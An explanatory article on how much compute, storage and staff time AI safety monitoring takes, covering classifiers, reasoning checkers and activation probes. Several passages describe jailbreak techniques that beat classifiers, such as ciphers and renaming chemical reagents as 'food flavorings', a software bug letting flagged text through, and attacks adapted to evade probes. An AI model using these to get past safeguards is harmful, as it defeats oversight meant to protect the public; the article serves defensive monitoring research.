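# The cost of interpretability tools and safety classifiers for frontier AI models, and how it limits monitoring

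## What is monitored, with what tools, and what do they consume?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies that build the most capable ones, called frontier models, run additional software to check what the models are doing. Some of these checks examine the text that goes in and comes out. Others examine the numbers the model computes in between, using tools from interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. Both kinds need chips, storage and staff, in amounts that are no longer small. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its most capable models in training and testing takes roughly 20% of the inference compute that the monitoring covers. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it, and such a percentage is called the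 monitoring overhead.

Developers monitor for misuse by users and for misbehaviour by the model itself, which can occur without a user asking for it. To detect misuse, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built detectors for prompts that try to extract instructions for biological weapons, described in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. OpenAI monitors for customers who use its models to hack, alongside defences such as access controls and hardened infrastructure. The monitoring behind the 20% figure is for misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI monitors its own agents, which are models that act through software tools, for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

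The distinction affects cost because the evidence is found in different places. A request for weapons instructions is usually visible in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues concentrated on prompts partly because input makes up the vast majority of the tokens a deployed model processes. Misbehaviour shows up in the model's actions and in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Reading that text can catch far more misbehaviour than reading actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), so a developer who leaves it out to save money gives up the best evidence.

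### What a model does with one token

A model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or a piece of one. It turns each token into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step, which works on the token by itself. Each layer outputs a revised list, and these lists are the token's activations. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token.

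Nearly all the work in a forward pass is multiplication by parameters, the fixed numbers that the model learned in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted them. In the standard design the attention step of one layer needs four square grids of parameters, each as wide and as tall as the model's width, and the feedforward step needs the equivalent of eight more. Leaving aside the table that turns tokens into numbers, the total N is therefore about

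N ≈ 12 × layers × width².

For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total. These two operations per parameter add up to about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters.

Developers keep the dimensions of their frontier models secret, which is why Cunningham and colleagues could publish only illustrative compute figures. The calculations here therefore use an invented model with 64 layers and a width of 16,384. By the formula, it has about 206 billion parameters and requires about 4.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for a conversation of 2,000 tokens.

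The 2N rule leaves out part of the attention step, in which the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. This computation grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it as 2 × layers × text length × width per token, which is small relative to 2N only while the text is much shorter than twelve times the width, or about 197,000 tokens for the example model. The comparisons add a negligible 4% to the total computation for an 8,000-token chat but double it for a 197,000-token agent transcript.

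Many current models also use only some of their parameters on any given token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, the N used to estimate arithmetic is the number of active parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the rule this way to Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters in total. The chips still have to hold all trillion parameters in memory, so memory use depends on the total. The example model has the older, dense design, in which every parameter is active.

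### Reading is cheaper than writing

Writing a token takes more chip time than reading one, although both require the same amount of computation under the 2N rule. Before a chip can multiply by a parameter, it has to fetch that parameter from memory. For the example model, at two bytes per parameter, fetching every parameter once moves about 412 gigabytes. When the model reads a prompt, all the tokens are already available, so it can process them in parallel with a single fetch. When it writes, each new token depends on the last, so it has to produce them one at a time and fetch the parameters again for each one.

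Servers reduce this problem by generating text for many users at once, so that each fetch of the model's parameters yields one new token per user. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, calculates how many tokens a chip must process at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Google's TPU v5e chip can do about 240 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte. Each two-byte parameter requires two operations per token, or one per byte, so the threshold is about 240 tokens. A single 240-token prompt is enough to reach it, but generating text requires 240 users waiting for a token at the same moment, which is hard to arrange outside bulk jobs.

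Even then, some of the work can't be shared between conversations. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every step, the model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already handled in a key-value cache. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (September 2026) points out that each conversation has its own cache, and that the chip rereads all of it for every new token. A bigger batch of users means more caches to read, so memory still limits the speed of this part, and the problem gets worse as the text gets longer.

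In two published measurements, reading a token took a little under half as much chip time as writing one. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, ran Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on 512 texts at once and used 76% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate when reading but 33% when writing. At those rates, the example model would need about 2 milliseconds of one TPU v4 chip's time to read a token and 4.5 to write one. On more recent hardware, the SGLang Team, in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), measured 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second for each eight-chip server, a ratio of 2.3.

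The difference in machine time between writing and reading a token is much larger on a lightly loaded server. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for Kimi K2.6, B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Reading all the prompts takes about B milliseconds, and writing all the replies takes about 868 + 0.5B milliseconds. A written token therefore takes about 70 times as much machine time as a read one with 100 users, and 12 times as much with 869. Real servers are more efficient, partly because they can read the next prompts while writing is held up by memory access. They can also use a small draft model to propose several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples writing speed. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Claude Sonnet 5 ($10 and $2 per million tokens), but its costs may have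 a different ratio.

Monitors mostly read text, which takes less chip time than writing it. A second model as large as the first, reading everything the first one wrote, would do the same number of operations in perhaps half the chip time. Two things reduce this advantage. A monitor that reasons at length before giving a verdict has to write that reasoning, which takes as much chip time as any other writing. A different model also cannot use the first model's cache, so it has to process the conversation's history from scratch, while the first model can reuse it at a lower price (Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on Sonnet 5).

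### The tools

The simplest tool is a separate classifier, usually a smaller model, that labels text as allowed or disallowed or gives it a risk score. It runs its own forward pass over all the text it checks.

A reviewer model is a general language model given written instructions to read a transcript and judge whether it shows misuse or misbehaviour. It needs no special training and can explain its verdict, but the explanation is charged at the rate for text the model writes.

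A probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations instead of its text. The simplest kind multiplies each number in one layer's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

A sparse autoencoder also works on activations, but its purpose is to make them easier to interpret. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents a layer's activations using only a few of them at a time. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable topic or behaviour, which they can rarely do with a single number from the original activations.

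For a particular prompt, circuit analysis traces how features or other parts of the model in one layer affect those in the next. A researcher can then follow some of the steps between a question and the model's answer.

Activations take up far more storage than text, which is a problem for tools that read them. The example model computes just over a million activations per token, counting one list of them per layer. At two bytes each, they take up about 2 megabytes, compared with a few bytes for the token's text. Anyone who wants to look at the activations later has to store them or run the model again.

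### Where the money goes

Every monitoring tool has a fixed cost, which the developer pays before using it. For a classifier or probe, most of this goes to data, training and testing. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on about 70,000 prompts generated by Claude models, half of them attempts to get bioweapons information and half harmless. They tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. A classifier that reads text can be reused with the next model, but a probe reads activations, which differ in each new model, so the developer pays part of its fixed cost again with each release.

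Monitoring also uses compute for each token it covers, so the total rises in proportion to traffic. Overhead percentages measure this per-token compute. The 2N rule gives a first estimate for any tool that is itself a language model. For example, a dense classifier with a tenth of the monitored model's parameters needs about a tenth as many operations for each token it reads.

The last cost is per flagged case, since a person or a larger model has to review each one. The number of flagged cases depends on the check's recall, which is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Because harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones, the false positive rate nearly always determines the workload.

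Even a low false positive rate can create a lot of work for staff. As an invented example, suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A check with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If staff spend ten minutes on each, the reviews take almost 1,700 hours a day, the full working day of about 210 people, and more than 99% of the flagged conversations are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues scored their detectors at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, so this example uses the lowest rate in their range. Their harmless test prompts included many that look dangerous, and they expected far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. Measures of computing power leave out both the staff time and the work that stops during a review. When OpenAI's system raises a top-priority alert,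 staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real violation within 30 minutes.

Recall also doesn't account for coverage, the share of a model's activity that any monitor examines. If harmful cases are spread evenly across that activity, a check with 90% recall and 50% coverage catches 45% of them. They may well be spread unevenly, and a developer that monitors the activity where it expects harm will then catch more than 45% if its guess is right and less if it isn't.

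Monitoring can also make users wait longer. A separate classifier that checks the model's output adds at least one forward pass of delay, according to Cunningham and colleagues, while a probe can produce its score as the model writes. A small classifier that checks prompts can run alongside the main model without delaying the first word. Reducing delay can take more computing power, because chips are most efficient when they process large batches. Pope and colleagues' PaLM setup could read a single text of 2,048 tokens in 0.29 seconds, at 43% of the chips' peak computing speed, or 512 such texts together in 85 seconds, at 76%. A monitor that has to clear a reply before the user sees it needs a delay of about 0.29 seconds, and so uses nearly twice as much chip time per token as one that can wait for a full batch. The slower monitor can only flag a reply after the user has received it.

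## What does it cost to have a second model check every output?

A separate classifier is itself a language model, so the 2N rule covers it too. A main model with N parameters that processes T tokens does about 2NT operations. A classifier with C parameters that reads R tokens does about 2CR. Dividing the second by the first gives the overhead:

overhead ≈ (C ÷ N) × (R ÷ T)

The first ratio compares the two models' sizes, and the second compares how much text each handles. If an 8-billion-parameter classifier reads every token of the example model's conversations once, R equals T and the overhead is 8 ÷ 206, or about 3.9%.

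The second ratio depends mostly on whether the classifier reads the user's input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found an average of 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, so only 3% of the text was output. On traffic like this, the 8-billion-parameter classifier would add about 0.1% if it read only the outputs and the full 3.9% if it also read the inputs.

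Those figures assume that the classifier reads each token once, but it may read tokens repeatedly if it checks an answer while the main model is still writing. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier has to process the text again at every check. If it checks an average Claude.ai exchange after every 50 tokens of output, and reads the input and the answer so far each time, it reads about 235,000 tokens in twelve checks. The main model processed 20,000, so the overhead rises from 3.9% to about 46%. A key-value cache avoids most of this repetition.

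A classifier can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. When Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do this, it wrote an average of 233 tokens about each input and 250 about each output. Together, these equal 2.4% of the tokens the classifier reads in an average exchange, and they add about 12% to the cost if a written token costs five times as much as a read one. But at the same prices, writing 483 tokens of reasoning about a 500-token exchange would make the check almost six times as expensive.

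### The first detailed public accounting

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published the first detailed account of what a classifier defence costs and achieves. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is allowed. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude that hadn't been trained to refuse then wrote examples of both allowed and forbidden prompts and answers. To add variety, the researchers used software to translate and rephrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks. They also added harmless queries written by contractors.

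They used this data to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and completes a sentence that says whether the prompt is harmful. After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off when the score crosses a threshold. Completing a sentence gave better detection for outputs as well, but the researchers chose the running score because it was simpler to use on an answer in progress.

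Anthropic built two versions. The first used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both classifiers and for the model they guarded, which by the formula means an overhead of about 100%. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None found a strategy that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But this version also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the research, says it took a lot of computing power to run.

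For the second version, the researchers trained classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and expanded the list of harmless topics. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated that the classifiers increased compute by 23.7%.

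Sharma and colleagues calculated that last figure by multiplying the average token counts above by each model's price per token on Anthropic's price list. They did not measure chip use. If output cost five times as much as input, as it does on Sonnet 5, the result implies that a token cost about 27% as much on Haiku as on Sonnet. The calculation assumes that the output classifier reads each answer once, after it is finished, although the real classifier scores answers as they stream.

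The input and output classifiers are the same size, but outputs make up only 3% of the text, so reading inputs accounts for about 23 of the 23.7 points and reading outputs for less than one. The output classifier seems to have been worth the extra compute. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, 14% of attacks got past Claude's safety training alone, and 2% got past it with the first version's input classifier added. Adding the output classifier as well cut this to 0.5%, stopping three-quarters of the remaining attacks.

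Attackers did get past a system of this kind in a later test, which Anthropic ran online for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included using ciphers and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader showed the attackers when they had succeeded.

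The average refusal rate also understates how often some users are refused. The second version's classifiers flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult but harmless science questions, against 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier test. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally make fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. When they trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones also caught more jailbreaks. A developer who picks a small classifier to save compute will therefore miss more attacks or block more harmless questions from users such as chemists.

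With training, though, a small classifier can outperform a larger model that hasn't been trained for the task. The researchers also tried unmodified Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, with instructions alone, with 32 worked examples, and with reasoning. The trained Haiku classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of these, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

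The simplest way to check an output is to hold it back until it is complete. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer would then reach the user all at once after twelve seconds. An alternative is to show the text immediately and check it afterwards, as in the asynchronous filter Microsoft announced for its Azure OpenAI service. This avoids the delay, but the user may see harmful text before the filter reacts.

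A classifier can avoid both problems if it keeps up with the main model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this by dividing the time the classifier needs for a decision by the time the main model needs per token. The system can block the next token before the user sees it if the ratio is below 1, but the text slows down to the classifier's pace if the ratio is above 1.

Suppose the main model writes a token every 20 milliseconds and the classifier needs 40 milliseconds for a decision. If the classifier checks every token separately, it takes twice as long as the main model, and the user gets 25 tokens a second instead of 50. If it checks ten tokens at a time, it can read them in parallel and may still need only about 40 milliseconds, so it keeps up with the main model, which takes 200 milliseconds to write them. However, the first words then take about a quarter of a second to appear,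 and the rest arrives in bursts.

Larger pieces of text are also easier to judge. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that checking single tokens leads to frequent calls and unstable decisions, because the classifier sees only fragments of meaning. It proposes checking whole sentences, holding each one in a small buffer until the classifier approves it.

A streaming classifier can let harmful text reach the user before it stops an answer. *From Judgment to Interference* describes a monitor trained on labels for individual tokens. It scored above 95%, comparable to classifiers that read the whole answer, after seeing on average only the first 18%. When Sharma and colleagues tested their output classifier on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the text users would have seen before the cutoff was already harmful in 1.17% of them. One apparent universal jailbreak in their red-teaming relied on a bug in the software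 around the classifier, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Streaming checks seem to cost more than the formula suggests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's pair of classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the output together with the input. Attackers could get Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", for instance, which looks innocent to a classifier that sees only the answer. The exchange classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens and caches the earlier text. Human red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt as with the old pair.

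It also cost about 50% more, which the researchers attributed to using a Haiku-sized model on the outputs instead of the old system's smaller one. But if outputs are only 3% of the text, using a bigger model on them should barely change the total. The researchers' traffic may have contained more output than the Claude.ai sample, but more likely, a token costs far more to check as it streams than as part of a long prompt, for the same reasons that writing a token costs more than reading one.

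### Guarding a larger model

The same classifier adds a smaller percentage of overhead when it checks a larger model, because C stays the same while N grows. The 8-billion-parameter classifier adds 3.9% to the example model and would add 1.9% to a model twice the size.

An estimate from outside Anthropic puts the overhead of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 at about 4%, and plausibly as high as 10%. It starts from an overhead of roughly 20% on Sonnet and assumes that Anthropic used a classifier of the same size for Opus 4. Opus 4's price was five times Sonnet's, which gives 4%. If Opus 4 costs only twice as much as Sonnet to run, the overhead is 10%.

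Anthropic's later figures suggest that this is too low. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that a successor system, which uses staged checks, needs 3.5% of the compute of the old pair of classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the successor would add roughly 1% to the compute for Opus 4 traffic, which implies nearly 30% for the old pair. The 1% is rounded, so 30% could be well off, but an old overhead of 4% would mean a new one of 0.14%, which would not round to 1%. One possible reason for the gap is that prices understated what the old system cost to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got a threefold saving just from moving to a newer Haiku-based classifier and improving the software around it, so the old system was evidently somewhat wasteful.

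The general point about size still holds, as long as a classifier of the same size can recognise harmful text from a more capable model.

### Classifiers that reason over a written policy

The classifiers described so far learn their rules from examples, so changing a rule requires retraining them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that instead take a written policy as input, along with the text to check. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy.

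OpenAI uses an internal model of the same type, called Safety Reasoner, on its own products. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and spends a relatively large amount of compute on applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute, which is an overhead of about 19% on the other 84%. That is close to Anthropic's 23.7%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the highest across several launches, and OpenAI doesn't say which launches or what the total includes. Safety Reasoner also checks images and video, and the compute this takes can't be estimated from chat token counts.

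A large checking model doesn't have to add much compute. The larger of the open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, is a further-trained version of gpt-oss-120b, which according to OpenAI has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. The formula gives an increase of about 2.5% in the example model's compute if the checker reads everything once, and 3.1% if it also writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each 2,000-token conversation. The checker must also read the policy, but the server can cache that text because it is the same for every conversation. These figures leave out memory and the extra chip time that writing takes. At 100 tokens a second, 500 tokens of reasoning take five seconds, which is far too slow for checking an answer as it streams. Developers have some control over this delay because they can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

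Reasoning doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models applied several policies to the same text at once and got credit only if they got every one right. The larger open model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. OpenAI's general reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, so here too, training for the task made up for a lot of the difference in size. Accuracy on any one policy would be higher, since a single mistake lost all credit. A developer could check each policy separately, but would pay for a new round of reasoning each time.

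OpenAI says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models on complex risks. These reasoning models offer flexibility, which is most useful when a risk is new or a developer has too few examples to train a classifier.

Because Safety Reasoner is slow and takes a lot of compute, OpenAI doesn't run it on everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner checks only that. If 3% of conversations touch on biology, Safety Reasoner doesn't need to run on the other 97%. The small classifier needs high recall, since Safety Reasoner doesn't check anything it misses. It can have many false positives, because each one leads only to a second check rather than a refusal. In some cases OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so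 that users don't have to wait, and intervenes afterwards if it finds something unsafe.

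## How cheap is a check that reads the model's own activations?

A separate classifier computes its own representation of a text's meaning, although the main model has already computed one. A probe avoids this duplication by reading the main model's activations.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, a developer collects transcripts and labels each one as harmful or harmless. The main model reads them all, and the developer saves the activations from one layer, often near the middle of the stack. In the example model, that layer produces a list of 16,384 numbers for each token. The simplest kind of probe, called a linear probe, computes

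score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of learned weights, w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts w · h + b to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that harmful transcripts score as close to 1 as possible and harmless ones as close to 0. This standard statistical method, called logistic regression, leaves the main model unchanged.

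A transcript has one label but many tokens, so the developer also needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is to average the activations over all tokens and score the average, but then a short harmful passage barely changes the score of a long text. Cunningham and colleagues also tried a moving average. They scored each token separately and updated a running score after each one, adding half the new token's score to half the previous running score. The final score is the highest value the running score reaches. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a 2,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The plain average is 0.06, barely above the 0.05 it would be without the harmful passage, while the moving average reaches 0.87 within five tokens of the passage's start.

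An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It computes two numbers per token, a value v and a relevance s, and takes an average of the values in which each token has weight eˢ. This seems to require going back over all the earlier tokens whenever the model writes a new one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind, show that it doesn't. The server only has to keep the average so far, A, and the sum of the weights so far, Z. For each new token it adds eˢ to Z and then moves A towards v:

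new A = A + (eˢ ÷ new Z) × (v − A)

The server can then discard the token's activations, and the work per token stays the same however long the text gets.

Training a probe takes little computing power. The example model could read 70,000 prompts, the number Cunningham and colleagues used, in about 19 chip-hours at the speed estimated earlier, assuming 500 tokens per prompt. Saving one layer's activations for every token would take 1.1 terabytes, or 2.3 gigabytes if the developer averaged them over each prompt. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) took up to two hours on one chip to train a probe on saved activations from a 70-billion-parameter model, and storage cost less than $10 a month. They spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including failed experiments and the larger classifiers they used for comparison.

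### The arithmetic

The probe scores one token with 16,384 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 33,000 operations. The forward pass that produced the activations took 4.1 × 10¹¹ operations, so the probe adds less than a ten-millionth to the example model's computation. The 8-billion-parameter classifier discussed earlier adds 3.9%, almost 500,000 times as much as the probe.

More elaborate probes still take little computation. Kramár and colleagues first pass the activations through a small network 100 numbers wide. On the example model, this would raise the probe's computation to about 3.3 million operations per token, less than a hundred-thousandth of the forward pass. Running a thousand linear probes on the same layer, each trained to detect a different kind of harm, would add 0.008% to the model's computation.

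### How much accuracy a probe gives up

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as those about medical treatment, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and requests for harmful help. For comparison, they used six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters as classifiers. They gave all six written instructions and also retrained some of the smaller ones for the task.

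The researchers measured accuracy mainly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The probes averaged more than 0.91, better than the 1-billion-parameter models and some models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but worse than the largest models. The researchers estimated that a probe used about a millionth of the computation of an 8-billion-parameter classifier.

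A classifier with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that developers need. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. On the hypothetical service with ten million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as the first stage of a cascade.

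Adding as few as 32 training examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it significantly, and with more examples it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This comparison favours the probe, because the researchers didn't give the language models the same extra training. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's labelling patterns for "high-stakes", though human labellers largely agreed with its labels. Some of the probe's errors suggest that it relied on individual words. For example, it classed a question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

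### Retraining one layer

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with a method that falls between a probe and a separate classifier. They copied the last layer of the main model and trained the copy to judge whether a prompt was harmful. The copy takes its input from the second-to-last layer, so it reuses all the main model's earlier computation. In the example model, each of the 64 layers has about 3.2 billion parameters, and running a copy of one adds 1.6% to the computation.

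The researchers compared both methods with separate classifiers of several sizes, all trained on the same bioweapons data. The retrained layer did about as well as a separate classifier that needed 25% of the main model's computation. The moving-average probe did better than a classifier that needed 2% and worse than one that needed 9%. The probe that averaged the activations did worse than even the smallest classifier, which needed 0.6%, so the rule for combining tokens mattered more than a several-fold increase in classifier size.

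Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The retrained layer's advantage seems to come from the large model it belongs to. Compared with separate classifiers that had the same test score, it made worse predictions on prompts similar to its training data but better ones on unfamiliar prompts, presumably because the large model had learned more about the world than a small classifier can.

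The retrained layer also adds computation for the main model. It judges a prompt by completing a sentence at the end of a question about it, and the main model has to read this question, which is about 100 words long. If that comes to 120 tokens, it adds 3% to the computation needed to read a 4,000-token prompt but more than doubles the computation for a 100-token one. Cunningham and colleagues also tried a probe that uses the same question, but it did no better than the moving average, which needs no question.

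These results may overstate the advantage of sharing computation. The researchers point out that longer training, or training on a larger model's outputs, could improve the small classifiers. The human-written attacks in their test set also came from people trying to beat a different defence.

### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because legitimate security work uses much of the same language. The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, almost all short, and tested them on other kinds of text. These included prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by combining a short request with large amounts of code.

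The table gives error rates for some of the probes and for two Gemini models that classified the prompts by following instructions. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
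| Linear probe, plain average | 99% | 0.5% | 70% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 14% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0% | 82% | 7.6% | 38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.2% | 11% | 3.7% |
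| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.0% |

The plain average fails on long prompts because the harmful request makes up a small part of the text. An attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh them. If ten harmful tokens each have 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, they determine about 60% of the score in a 1,000-token prompt but less than 0.2% in a 900,000-token prompt.

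The MultiMax probe, one of the team's new designs, replaces the average with a maximum. It has several sets of weights, called heads, which can each learn to recognise a different sign of an attack, and it adds up each head's highest token score. Harmless text can no longer dilute the signal, but a very long prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. If each token in a harmless 900,000-token prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a false alarm, about 59% of such prompts would set one off. The version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

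The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting the score of a harmful passage. The probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts.

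Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. For the example model, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt would take up 29 gigabytes. The researchers couldn't fit their full training set into their chips' memory, so they had to write software to move data in and out.

The rolling attention probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the exact order of the best methods is uncertain. The probe was better than Flash at catching known jailbreaks, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%. People who try to evade a probe can often succeed, and the Google researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence. Google has since used the findings to add probes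 to the public versions of Gemini.

The cost of running the finished probe doesn't include the many training runs it took to find a good design. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on a validation set. They also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and improves programs. The best of these designs did about as well as the rolling attention probe.

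### Whether the original activations matter

Probes might be more accurate than text classifiers because activations could contain information about the model's behaviour that is missing from its text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a monitor's accuracy depends on the activations the model produced when it acted.

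The researchers used four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. In the main task, a model read an anecdote from an online forum and decided whether its author was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. They used adapters instead of linear probes. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that switch on after the conversation and let the model answer a question about it, using the activations already in its cache.

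Researchers trained one kind of monitor on a model's activations from the original conversation. Other kinds had to predict the same behaviour from the same model's activations as it read an altered version afresh. One version paraphrased the user's message, another put the exact text of the conversation into a single message, and a third added a note saying that the conversation was a replay. The monitors with the original activations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the two kinds that used the exact text and 0.87 to 0.91 for those that used the paraphrase. Across all the tests, which included a second task about hidden instructions in computer code, using the original activations raised the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

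Anyone who could run the same text through the same model again could therefore get most of the useful information. But on the example model, processing a token again takes over 12 million times as much computation as applying a linear probe. In these tests, the main advantage of using the original activations was avoiding that extra computation.

The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour. The tests covered only one-word answers from models with their reasoning switched off, and activations may reveal more about behaviour that develops over a long task. Every monitor used the model whose behaviour it was predicting, so the results don't show that a different model could judge the text equally well.

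### Costs that the operation count leaves out

Getting activations out of the serving software can take far more time than the probe's arithmetic. This software is fast partly because it fixes the sequence of operations in advance and reuses memory as soon as it can. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that the usual tools for inspecting a model interrupt this process and force the server to run the model in a slower way. The standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, doesn't offer access to important internal states, so IBM's developers wrote the plug-in described in *vLLM Hook v1* (2026).

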